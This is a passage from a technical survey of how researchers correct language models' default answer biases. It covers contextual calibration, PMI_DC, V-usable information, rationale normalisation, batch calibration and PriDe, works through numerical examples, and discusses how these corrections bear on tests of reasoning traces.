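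Other recent variants keep the original problem or add to it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) computes the area over a curve of accuracy instead of a curve of how often the answers match. Unless the curve is rescaled, a model that is always wrong would get the highest possible score. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines a benchmark score computed by removing one step at a time and averaging the absolute change in the answer's probability. This score has no baseline for removing an irrelevant step, and it treats a step that made the answer less likely the same as one that supported it.

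## Measuring a model's default with an empty input

Shuffled options and kappa correct a score for a whole dataset. Contextual calibration corrects each single answer by dividing the template prior out of its probabilities. The researcher measures that prior with an empty, or null, input such as "N/A" in place of the question. ("Calibration" more often means making a model's confidence match its accuracy, which is a different thing.)

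The method comes from *Calibrate Before Use*, by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), who tested it on GPT-3 and GPT-2. Those models are obsolete, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest. The calculation is still used, and similar calculations measure how much a text contributes to an answer.

### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues studied prompts that contain a few solved examples followed by a new case. In a sentiment task, the examples might be "Subpar acting" with the label Negative and "Beautiful film" with the label Positive. Reordering one set of four examples raised the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

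Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases:

- Majority-label bias is a preference for answers that are common among the examples. On a set of factual questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, although a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time.
- Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one negative, in that order, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time.
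- Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training data. On encyclopedia entries divided evenly among 14 categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The examples in the prompt cause the first two biases, while the third is already in the model. Together, they usually shifted all the answers in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a high probability for almost every review, but it was 94% accurate when a review counted as positive only if that probability was above 68%, instead of 50%. The model separated good reviews from bad ones, and only the cutoff was wrong. Finding the best cutoff takes labeled data, but the null input can be used to estimate it without any.

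### Dividing out the default

With the two example reviews in the prompt and "N/A" as the third, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. Ideally it would have given 50%. To correct the answer for a real review, the researcher divides each label's probability by its probability for the null input and rescales the results to add up to 1. If label i has a raw probability of p_i and a null-input probability of c_i, its corrected probability is

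q_i = (p_i / c_i) / Σ_j (p_j / c_j)

The table applies this to three reviews, using 61.8% and 38.2% as the null-input probabilities.

| Raw probability of Positive | Positive, divided | Negative, divided | Corrected probability of Positive | The same in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.68 / 0.618 = 1.100 | 0.32 / 0.382 = 0.838 | 57% | 0.75 − 0.48 = 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.971 | 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.047 | 48% | 0.41 − 0.48 = −0.08 |
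| 98% | 0.98 / 0.618 = 1.586 | 0.02 / 0.382 = 0.052 | 97% | 3.89 − 0.48 = 3.41 |

The second review changes from positive to negative because the model gives Positive 60% with this review but more than 60% with no review. The raw 60% had looked like weak evidence of a good review.

The last column shows that dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting it in log-odds. In the ratio of two corrected probabilities, the sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

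ln(q₁ / q₂) = ln(p₁ / p₂) − ln(c₁ / c₂)

With two labels, these logarithms are the log-odds of the first label. The default of 61.8% is worth 0.48, and the correction takes 0.48 off every review. In percentage points, that is a loss of 12 for the review at 60% and only 1 for the review at 98%, so confident answers survive. (Zhao and colleagues' own formula passes the divided scores through a softmax function instead of rescaling them. It picks the same label, but the subtraction is then no longer exact.)

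With more than two options, the subtraction applies to the log ratio of any two. Suppose a model is given the triangle question with no trace and assigns the letters A to D probabilities of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. With the question emptied of content, it assigns A 40% and the others 20% each. Dividing the first set of probabilities by the second gives 1, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which rescale to 25%, 44%, 19% and 12%. The model answered A, but the question's content moved it towards B, the correct answer.

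In a truncation test, the correction would avoid mistaking a letter preference for dependence on the trace. If a model answers B with its trace and A without it, the change counts as a flip. But if the corrected answer without the trace is still B, the flip came from a preference for the letter A. The trace may still have made the model much more confident.

### What calibration did for GPT-3

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three null inputs: "N/A", the empty string and the marker that some models use for a hidden word. The choice of null input affected accuracy. On a sentiment task with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the" as the null input, 74.2% with "N/A" alone and 79.0% with all three inputs averaged.

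"Calibrate Before Use" gives the largest gain as 30 percentage points. This matches the result for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on sorting news articles by topic without examples, where accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. But the paper reports a larger gain for the same model on encyclopedia entries, from 22.0% to 59.7%.

The gains were uneven. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, calibration changed the largest model's accuracy by less than 2 points, regardless of how many examples the prompt contained. On sentiment classification with eight examples, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0% but did not improve the largest model's, which was already 95.6%. Calibration can only correct errors caused by bias, so a small gain may mean that the model had little bias or that it could not do the task.

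### Competition between wordings

Contextual calibration suits tasks with a fixed set of short labels. When the options are phrases that change with each question, a model may also favour one for its wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and most of the probability for a bath goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. The rarer phrase "whirlpool bath" therefore gets little, even though the model has interpreted the question correctly.

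Their remedy is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information, which compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short, generic piece of the prompt:

PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) ]

Here x is the question, y is an answer, and x_domain is a generic string, such as "the answer is:", that sets up the task without stating the question. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the generic string, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. The model picks "puddle" if answers are ranked by raw probability. But "whirlpool bath" has the higher PMI_DC score, because the question makes it 200 times as likely and "puddle" only 10 times as likely.

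Like contextual calibration, PMI_DC divides by a default. It differs mainly in how the researcher measures that default, and it works for answers of any length. On the five datasets where Holtzman and colleagues could compare the two methods for the largest GPT-3, PMI_DC scored 1 to 7 points higher on four, and contextual calibration scored 4 points higher on the fifth. Contextual calibration in its original form is still awkward to use with labels of several tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts it by adjusting the probability of the whole label for its length before dividing by the prior.

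On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, PMI_DC raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%, but on the easier ARC questions it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers in ARC are stock phrases, such as a description of water evaporating and condensing. Phrases that are likely even without the question are therefore more often correct, and dividing by their prior probability discards useful knowledge as if it were bias.

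The explanation that wordings compete for probability is less well supported than the method. Holtzman and colleagues removed this competition from a set of cause-and-effect questions by reversing them, so that the model scored the same final sentence after each option. If competition were the main problem, raw probabilities should have given higher accuracy on the reversed questions. Across the four sizes of GPT-3, accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, whereas PMI_DC had raised it by 1.2 to 6 points on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences were less natural, which may have cancelled out a gain.

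### Scoring what a text contributes, in bits

A null input can also serve as the zero point for measuring how much information a text provides. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) notes that encrypting a text removes no information in the classical sense, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a given model can no longer use that information. The paper therefore measures the information usable by a family of models V, such as all the versions of a language model that fine-tuning could produce.

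They measure it by fine-tuning the same model twice. One version, g′, learns to predict the label y from the input x. The other, g, sees an empty string in place of every input, so all it can learn is how common each label is. The pointwise V-information of one example is the difference between their log-probabilities for the correct label:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The average over the dataset estimates the V-information, which is the uncertainty about the label without the input minus the uncertainty with it. If the input is unrelated to the label, the V-information is zero, however common the most frequent label is. Accuracy would still vary between such datasets, because always guessing the most frequent label scores higher when that label is more common.

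Suppose the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and 70% of the sentences are. If g′ gives the correct label 90% probability for one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, the grammatical one has a PVI of log₂(0.9 / 0.7) = 0.36 bits and the ungrammatical one has log₂(0.9 / 0.3) = 1.58 bits. The model is equally confident in both, but the second sentence raised the probability of the correct label more, from a base rate of 30% rather than 70%. If g′ gives the correct label only 60% for a grammatical sentence, the PVI is −0.22 bits. The prediction is still correct, but the input has lowered the correct label's probability below the 70% base rate.

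Ethayarajh and colleagues found strongly negative values in a real dataset of this kind. "Wash you!", labeled ungrammatical, had a PVI of −4.6 bits, so the sentence made that label about 25 times less probable. Some of the examples with the lowest scores were mislabeled.

An empty string may be an unusual input for an ordinary model, but fine-tuning avoids this problem because g is trained only on empty inputs. After fine-tuning, however, g's prior describes the dataset's labels instead of the original model's default, and a test of reasoning needs that default. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) replaces the fine-tuning with prompts, which brings the measurement closer to the model as people use it. It also cites work in which a score built on PVI tracked how information flows through good reasoning chains.

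For a reasoning trace, the baseline would be the question-only prior. PVI would then have the same weakness as the log-probability score in *LIFT*, which still depends on that prior.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) encountered defaults a year before contextual calibration, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. A rationale is the set of words in a text that a person or program has marked as the reason for its label. Researchers test a rationale by keeping only the marked words to see whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency), or by deleting them to see whether it changes (comprehensiveness). They use truncation and ablation to test reasoning traces for the same two properties.

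If p(·) is the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text, the definitions are

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without rationale))

One of their datasets contains comments by Wikipedia editors, labeled for whether they include a personal attack. A comment that says "have a good one" has no attack to mark, so its rationale is empty. The empty rationale still scored 0.971 for sufficiency, because the model predicts "no attack" for an empty text.

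Carton and colleagues therefore measure how far the full text moves the model from its answer to an empty one, and rescale both scores by that distance:

null difference = max(0, p(full text) − p(empty text))

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of empty text)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

The denominator in the second formula also equals the null difference. The table shows the calculation for two invented comments, using a model that assigns 95% probability to "no attack" when the text is empty.

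| | Friendly comment, nothing marked | Insult, two words marked |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | No attack | Attack |
| p(full text) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| p(empty text) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p(rationale only) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| p(text without rationale) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Null difference | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency, raw and normalised | 0.98 → 0 | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Comprehensiveness, raw and normalised | 0 → 0 | 0.45 → 0.50 |

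By raw sufficiency, the empty rationale is the better of the two. After normalising, it scores 0, as it should.

The same correction showed how a default answer can make a model seem less dependent on evidence than it is. On a fact-checking dataset, deleting the evidence affected the model's "refutes" predictions more than its "supports" predictions. Normalising removed most of this gap, which suggests that the model answered "supports" by default, so deleting the evidence had less room to change those predictions. A similar gap on film reviews remained after normalising, so a default can't explain it.

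When the null difference is small, dividing by it makes the scores sensitive to slight errors in the probabilities. For the friendly comment, an error of 0.01 in one probability would change normalised sufficiency from 0 to 0.5.

### Label bias in current models

Larger and better-trained models have weaker biases on average, but the biases persist. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) review the calibration work of 2021 to 2024 in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* and conclude that the phenomenon "has not aged out".

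Models' preferences for an answer letter vary widely. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ovcharov showed models only the answer options from four-option questions in Ukraine's examination for judges. The set of 8,128 items excluded those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. Ovcharov calculated the score expected from letter preference alone in the same way that kappa calculates expected agreement, but with the answer key in place of a second set of answers.

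| Model | Chose A | B | C | D | Correct without the question | Expected from habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |

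Llama scores above chance almost entirely because it favors A, which is correct in 29% of the items. GPT-5.6 has almost no letter preference but gets half the answers right from the options alone. Hiding the question therefore doesn't produce a null input for GPT-5.6, and a researcher who calibrated with this prompt would subtract legal knowledge along with any bias. Measuring the template prior requires removing the options too.

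A strong model's habit of favoring certain answer positions can distort its answers to individual items. When Ovcharov moved the correct option to each position in turn on 400 of the items, Sonnet 4.6 chose it 12% of the time when it was listed first and 65% of the time when it was listed last.

Models also have default answers to yes-or-no questions. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", mostly with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes or its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no, whichever was lower. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. The smallest Qwen3 model accepted nearly every inference, valid or not.

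Claude Opus 4.7, one of the stronger models, had no noticeable lean on questions without a negation, answering about 89% of the valid inferences and 87% of the invalid ones correctly. On negated questions, it answered "no" about three quarters of the time, whichever answer was correct. The answer key may explain part of this lean. If someone might be at a party, it doesn't follow that they probably will be, but it doesn't follow that this is false either. "No" is therefore a defensible answer to "Is it false that it is probable...?", but the key counts it as wrong. Without the negated questions, Hasan and colleagues still found only 10 models above 50%, and the small models with the strongest habits were still at the bottom.

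Defaults have more room to affect answers to questions of opinion, which have no correct answer to counteract them. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Huang asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations, whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. With its thinking mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". Huang attributes 70 of those points to the word itself and 21 to its position in the list of options. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. With so many estimates per model, a few biases would appear by chance, but not ones as large as Sonnet 4.5's. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases.

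The words chosen as labels can matter more than the task. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, kept the same film reviews and changed only the two words that stood for positive and negative. With "strong" and "weak" as labels, Qwen3.5-9B gave each answer about half the time, as it should have. With "kind" and "cruel", it answered "kind" for nearly all 200 reviews. Across five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the model collapsed toward the label it had preferred before seeing any examples in 33 of 45 cases. This fits the idea that the preference was already in the model, but word frequency, which Zhao and colleagues had proposed as the cause, predicted it poorly. Where one label was clearly more common than the other, the model favoured the common one in only 7 of 14 cases.

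Contextual calibration needs answer probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, suggest sampling many answers instead and warn that this is less precise. With 100 samples, an estimated default of 61.8% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the review at 60% is above or below the default.

### What the subtraction assumes

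All of these corrections treat a model's log-odds as a sum of two parts:

log-odds for a question = evidence in the question + bias

The correction assumes that the null input contains no evidence, so that it measures only the bias, and that the bias is the same for every question, so that one subtraction works for all of them. If either assumption fails, part of the default stays in the result. Suppose a review has no evidence either way and the model's bias on it is 0.90 towards Positive, but the null input gives 0.48. The correction then leaves 0.42, and the review still comes out as 60% Positive.

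Several recent results suggest that a model's bias is not constant. Opus 4.7 had no lean on plain questions and a strong one on negated questions, so a single correction for both would help on one kind and hurt on the other. Bhatt and Ivanova estimated corrections in one setting and applied them in another, for 12 open models. They counted a transfer as a success if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only 10% of transfers between models succeeded, along with 10% between prompt formats and 22% between datasets. A researcher therefore has to measure the default with the same model and prompt format as the test, and preferably on the same kind of question.

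This is a particular problem for tests of reasoning, because deleting a trace changes the prompt and may change the bias too. If the bias stayed the same, it would cancel when the researcher subtracts the log-odds without the trace from the log-odds with it, and no null input would be needed. Since the bias may differ, each condition needs its own estimate, made with a null input that keeps everything in the prompt except the content under test.

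Assuming that a null input is neutral is no safer. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, contextual calibration rebalanced the two labels in only 16 of 45 cases of collapse. On four-option exam questions, it lowered the accuracy of one of Bhatt and Ivanova's models by 9.5 to 14 points.

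## When an empty input is not neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that an input such as "N/A" contains no evidence for any answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a task where this assumption fails. In QNLI, a model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence answers the question, with "entailment" as the label for yes. Given the prompt "Question: N/A, Sentence: N/A, Answer:", Google's PaLM 2 favoured "entailment", probably because the question and sentence were identical.

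The measured default is then the model's bias plus the evidence from the match. Suppose the model has no bias and the match is worth 1.5 in log-odds. The researcher measures a default of 82% for entailment and subtracts 1.5 from every real pair. A sentence that the model correctly accepted with 73% probability drops to 38%, so the correction creates an error. On QNLI, calibrating the small version of PaLM 2 with null inputs lowered its accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above guessing.

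If this explanation were right, subtracting too much from entailment should produce too few entailment answers, but Zhou and colleagues report that the corrected scores leaned towards entailment. Their notation suggests they may have divided log-probabilities instead of probabilities, which would reverse the correction. Null inputs also work on some tasks with two texts. The larger PaLM 2 gained 5 points on QNLI from the same correction, and one of Bhatt and Ivanova's models, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 8.7 and 11.7 points on two other tasks that compare sentences.

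### Random words and generated sentences

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. They drew as many words as the average input contains, repeated this M = 20 times and averaged the model's answers:

prior(y) = (1/M) Σ_j p(y | random text j)

They then divided each label's probability by its prior, as in contextual calibration. This method, domain-context calibration, finds a bias that "N/A" misses. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words. When the words came from a collection of tweets, their vocabulary was enough to make it give "hate" 95%, although the tweets were split almost evenly between the two labels.

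On three tweet datasets with this problem, GPT-J's average macro-F1, which weights every class equally, was 50.8 without calibration, 48.4 when calibrated with null inputs and 64.2 when calibrated with words from the tweets. GPT-3's corresponding scores were 47.4, 49.8 and 61.8. Fei and colleagues report average improvements of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 across all their datasets. They also found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" on sentiment tasks produced too many positive answers, which suggests the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative. Even a single random English word worked better overall.

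Random words worked less well on QNLI, where they lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy to 65.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds spurious relations among the words. A random sentence also doesn't answer a random question, so "not entailment" is arguably the correct response. When a task is about the relation between two texts, there may be no neutral input, because a matching pair is evidence for yes and an unrelated pair is evidence for no.

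He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, had GPT-4 write a large set of null inputs, from strings of symbols to full sentences. BERT then estimated how likely the task's answer format, such as "It is about" and a blank for the label, was to follow each input. "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996 and a row of slashes scored 0.0008. They preferred inputs with high scores, which avoids prompts so odd that they might disrupt the model. But a sentence can fit the format and still favour a label. For example, "A message without purpose." scored 0.9979, and it could pass for a negative review.

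They then retrained the model to give every label the same probability on these inputs. With K labels, the distance from equal probabilities is

D = −ln K − (1/K) Σ_y ln p(y | null input)

D is 0 when all labels are equally likely, and 0.22 when two labels get 80% and 20%. Training lowered D for individual inputs and for the average over each batch. It changed only about 0.1% of the parameters of RoBERTa, a small model from 2019. On tasks with no labeled data, training stopped after one batch because further training made the model worse.

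Without examples in the prompt, correcting RoBERTa's outputs raised its average score on eight datasets from 44.3 to 51.1, and retraining the model raised it to 54.0. Retraining produces a different model, so a researcher who wants to test the original should use the generated inputs only to measure its prior. In Guo and Yuan's experiments on label collapse, a null-prompt correction of this kind rebalanced exactly the same cases as contextual calibration.

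### Averaging the answers to real inputs

Zhou and colleagues gave up on artificial inputs. Their method, batch calibration, takes the model's average prediction over M real inputs as its prior:

prior(y) = (1/M) Σ_i p(y | input i)

If a model gives "entailment" an average probability of 70%, the correction treats 70% as neutral. The correction needs no labels or extra calls to the model, and about 10 inputs were enough for strong results. The table shows accuracy with one solved example per class in the prompt.

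| Correction | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% | 81.2% | 64.7% |
| Null inputs | 62.4% | 77.8% | 56.9% | 69.7% |
| Random words from the task | 65.0% | 76.9% | 65.6% | 69.0% |
| Batch average | 74.4% | 81.1% | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Without an example in the prompt, batch calibration raised the small model's average only from 63.0% to 64.1%, so some of the bias it removes probably comes from the examples.

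Results on newer models are mixed. In Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions from 59.0% to 85.5%, compared with 70.8% for contextual calibration, but hardly changed accuracy on four-option exam questions. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked two open models of 14 and 22 billion parameters to find faults in computer logs. Half the logs were faulty, but neither contextual nor batch calibration consistently brought the models' answers closer to an even split.

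### Rotating and shifting the boundary

Zhou and colleagues also compare the corrections geometrically. On a plot with the score for "yes" on one axis and the score for "no" on the other, an uncorrected model changes its answer along the diagonal, where the two are equal. If c is the prior, dividing by it moves this boundary to

p(yes) = p(no) × c(yes) / c(no)

This is a line through the origin with a different slope, so division rotates the boundary. Subtracting the prior gives

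p(yes) = p(no) + c(yes) − c(no)

This line is parallel to the diagonal, so subtraction shifts the boundary.

Whether the correction is a rotation or a shift depends on the scale. Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so a rotation on a plot of probabilities becomes a shift on a plot of log-probabilities. If the two labels' probabilities add up to 1, subtracting raw probabilities also gives the same answers as dividing them, because both rules choose "yes" when p(yes) is greater than c(yes).

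Dividing by the prior and subtracting it can favor different answers when the model gives some probability to other words. Suppose the prior is 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", and for a real input the model gives "yes" 30%, "no" 20% and other words the rest. Division correctly produces a tie, because the ratio of "yes" to "no" is the same as in the prior. Subtraction gives −0.3 for "yes" and −0.2 for "no", so "no" wins without any evidence for it. A researcher can avoid this by working with log-odds.

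For tasks with two labels, Guo and Yuan reduce all these methods to answering "yes" if the log-odds of "yes" are above a cut-off. The methods differ only in how they set the cut-off.

| Method | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0 |
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for "N/A" and similar inputs |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds for random words from the task |
| Generated null inputs | Log-odds for the null prompts |
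| Batch calibration | Average log-odds over real inputs |

### A batch in which 90% of the answers are "yes"

Averaging a model's log-odds over real inputs removes the effect of their evidence only if the evidence for "yes" and the evidence for "no" cancel out. Suppose a model's bias adds 1.2 to the log-odds of "yes". Evidence shifts the log-odds toward the correct answer, by 3 on clear questions and by 1 on unclear ones. If half the "yes" questions and half the "no" questions are clear, the average log-odds are 1.2 in a balanced batch but 2.8 in a batch where "yes" is correct 90% of the time.

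| Question | Evidence | Before correction | Corrected with balanced batch | Corrected with 90% "yes" batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Unclear yes | 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Unclear no | −1 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Clear no | −3 | −1.8 | −3.0 | −4.6 |

Before correction, the model is wrong only on the unclear "no" questions, so its accuracy on the 90% batch is 95%. Subtracting that batch's own average corrects those answers but turns every unclear "yes" into a "no", and accuracy falls to 55%. Subtracting the balanced batch's average instead would have raised accuracy to 100%.

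If evidence for the two answers is equally strong on average, the batch average is

bias + (2π − 1) × e

where π is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and e is the average strength of the evidence. Here the second term is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the correction removes this much evidence along with the bias. The error disappears when π is one half. It also grows with e, so a skewed batch does more harm to a model that uses the evidence well.

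*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes batch calibration with an average of probabilities instead of log-odds.

With that paper's version, the skewed batch gives a cut-off of 2.0. The unclear "yes" questions still get a "yes", but at 54% instead of the 73% that their evidence supports.

Zhou and colleagues' results fit this account. When the prompt contained no example, batch calibration clearly lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy on four of the 13 tasks: MRPC, QQP, BoolQ and CB. All four have uneven answer keys. In MRPC, for example, about two-thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. The paper doesn't explain the losses. With one example per class in the prompt, the same correction helped on all four tasks. The examples had probably made the model more biased, so removing the bias improved accuracy by more than losing the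 evidence reduced it.

The paper also offers a partial remedy, which is to use labeled data to choose a multiple of the average to subtract, either below or above 1. This raised accuracy from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB and from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, but the average gain across the 13 tasks was only 1 point.

A researcher who knew the true base rate could account for it, but unlabeled inputs don't reveal it directly. If 80% of a model's answers are "yes", the model may be biased or most of the correct answers may be "yes". *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) says its main limitation is assuming that labels are equally common, and notes that the true rates are hard to estimate from a few examples.

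Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the problem by averaging over a separate set with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer. About 100 questions were enough for a stable correction. This requires labels, which researchers testing reasoning on a benchmark usually have. The set must still be balanced after any filtering. If a researcher keeps only the questions that a model answered correctly, and the model tends to answer "yes", too many of the remaining questions will have "yes" as the correct answer.

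### Moving the options

For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can balance the evidence within each question by moving the options. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, assume that the log-probability of a letter is the sum of a preference for the letter, a belief about the option beside it, and a constant. They rotate the options until each has appeared once beside each letter. The beliefs then add up to the same total for every letter, and only the preference differs:

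letter prior(i) ∝ exp( average over rotations of ln p(letter i) )

Suppose the triangle question has only two options, 17 cm and 30 cm. The model gives A a probability of 60% when A is 17 cm and 90% when A is 30 cm, which correspond to log-odds of 0.41 and 2.20. Their average, 1.30, is the preference for A, equivalent to a prior of 79%. Half their difference, 0.90, is the evidence for 30 cm, equivalent to a probability of 71%. The model chose A both times, but apart from its preference for A, it favoured 30 cm, the correct length.

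This calculation needs no labels, and an uneven answer key doesn't affect it. But it requires several calls per question, so Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates the letter prior on a small share of the questions and divides it out of the predictions for the rest. They tested it on 20 models, mostly from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families. On the exam questions of MMLU, estimating the prior from 5% of the questions raised average accuracy by 1.2 points with 1.15 times the usual computation. Rotating the options of every question and averaging the answers raised it by 4.9 points with four times the usual computation. Some of that extra gain may come from averaging several answers, and some from letter preferences that vary between questions.

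The priors transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, whereas most of Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections failed their stricter test of transfer between datasets.

Moving the options reveals preferences for letters and positions, but not for the content of an answer. Most of the yes-no bias that Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from the word itself, and that part would remain wherever the word appeared. PriDe can also fail on scales. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models rate texts on numbered scales and then reversed the numbering. Neither PriDe nor contextual calibration reduced the number of ratings that changed.

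### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning often weakens position bias without any correction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy across the four positions. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the gap shrank for six of eight. It fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points for the largest Qwen3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

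The paper describes models trained for extended reasoning as nearly immune, though its multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models. The gap was also larger in other languages. For GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning, it was 20.8 points in Chinese.

On questions without a correct answer, reasoning can make position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this bias in the economic choices of four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and changed direction for Qwen 3, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made the choices more consistent, which might have inflated the estimates but can't explain the change of direction. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models judging other models' answers favoured the last option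 more on questions of human preference than on factual questions.

These studies measure the bias of reasoning models, but not whether calibration would reduce it. Bhatt and Ivanova leave reasoning traces to future work. The usual correction may do little, because by the end of a trace the model often gives one answer nearly all the probability. If it gives B 99.9%, subtracting a bias of 0.48 in log-odds leaves 99.8%. Any preference for B may already have influenced the trace, and correcting the last step can't undo that. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) also notes that calibration methods need a fixed set of labels, so they can't be applied to the trace's free text.

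A researcher can still measure the combined effect by reordering the options, letting the model write a new trace for each order, and comparing the final answers. In a truncation test, however, cutting the trace may bring back a bias that the reasoning had removed.

### When a provider withholds probabilities

OpenAI didn't release probabilities for GPT-3.5, so Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each prompt and used the frequencies. PriDe averages the logarithms of these frequencies, but a letter that never appears has a frequency of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A letter missing from 100 samples could have any probability up to about 3%. Adding a small count to every letter makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the size of that count.

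The measured default also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A temperature below 1 exaggerates the model's preferences. At 0.7, a default of 61.8% appears as about 67%, so a researcher who wants the model's own probabilities should sample at 1.

Asking many questions once each is a more efficient way to estimate a model's average letter preference than asking one question many times. With 1,000 questions and a balanced answer key, the margin of error for a letter chosen 25% of the time is about 2.7 percentage points. This method gives the model's overall rate of choosing each letter, but not the log-odds needed to correct a single answer.

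Sampling also makes answers change by chance. To measure this, Wang and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on 200 film reviews and compared the result with the effect of reversing the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 5% of its ratings when the prompt was repeated and 16.5% when the scale was reversed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 16% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the repeated run, a researcher might have concluded that DeepSeek was more sensitive than Claude to the order of the scale.

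## Removing the stated answer instead of the reasoning

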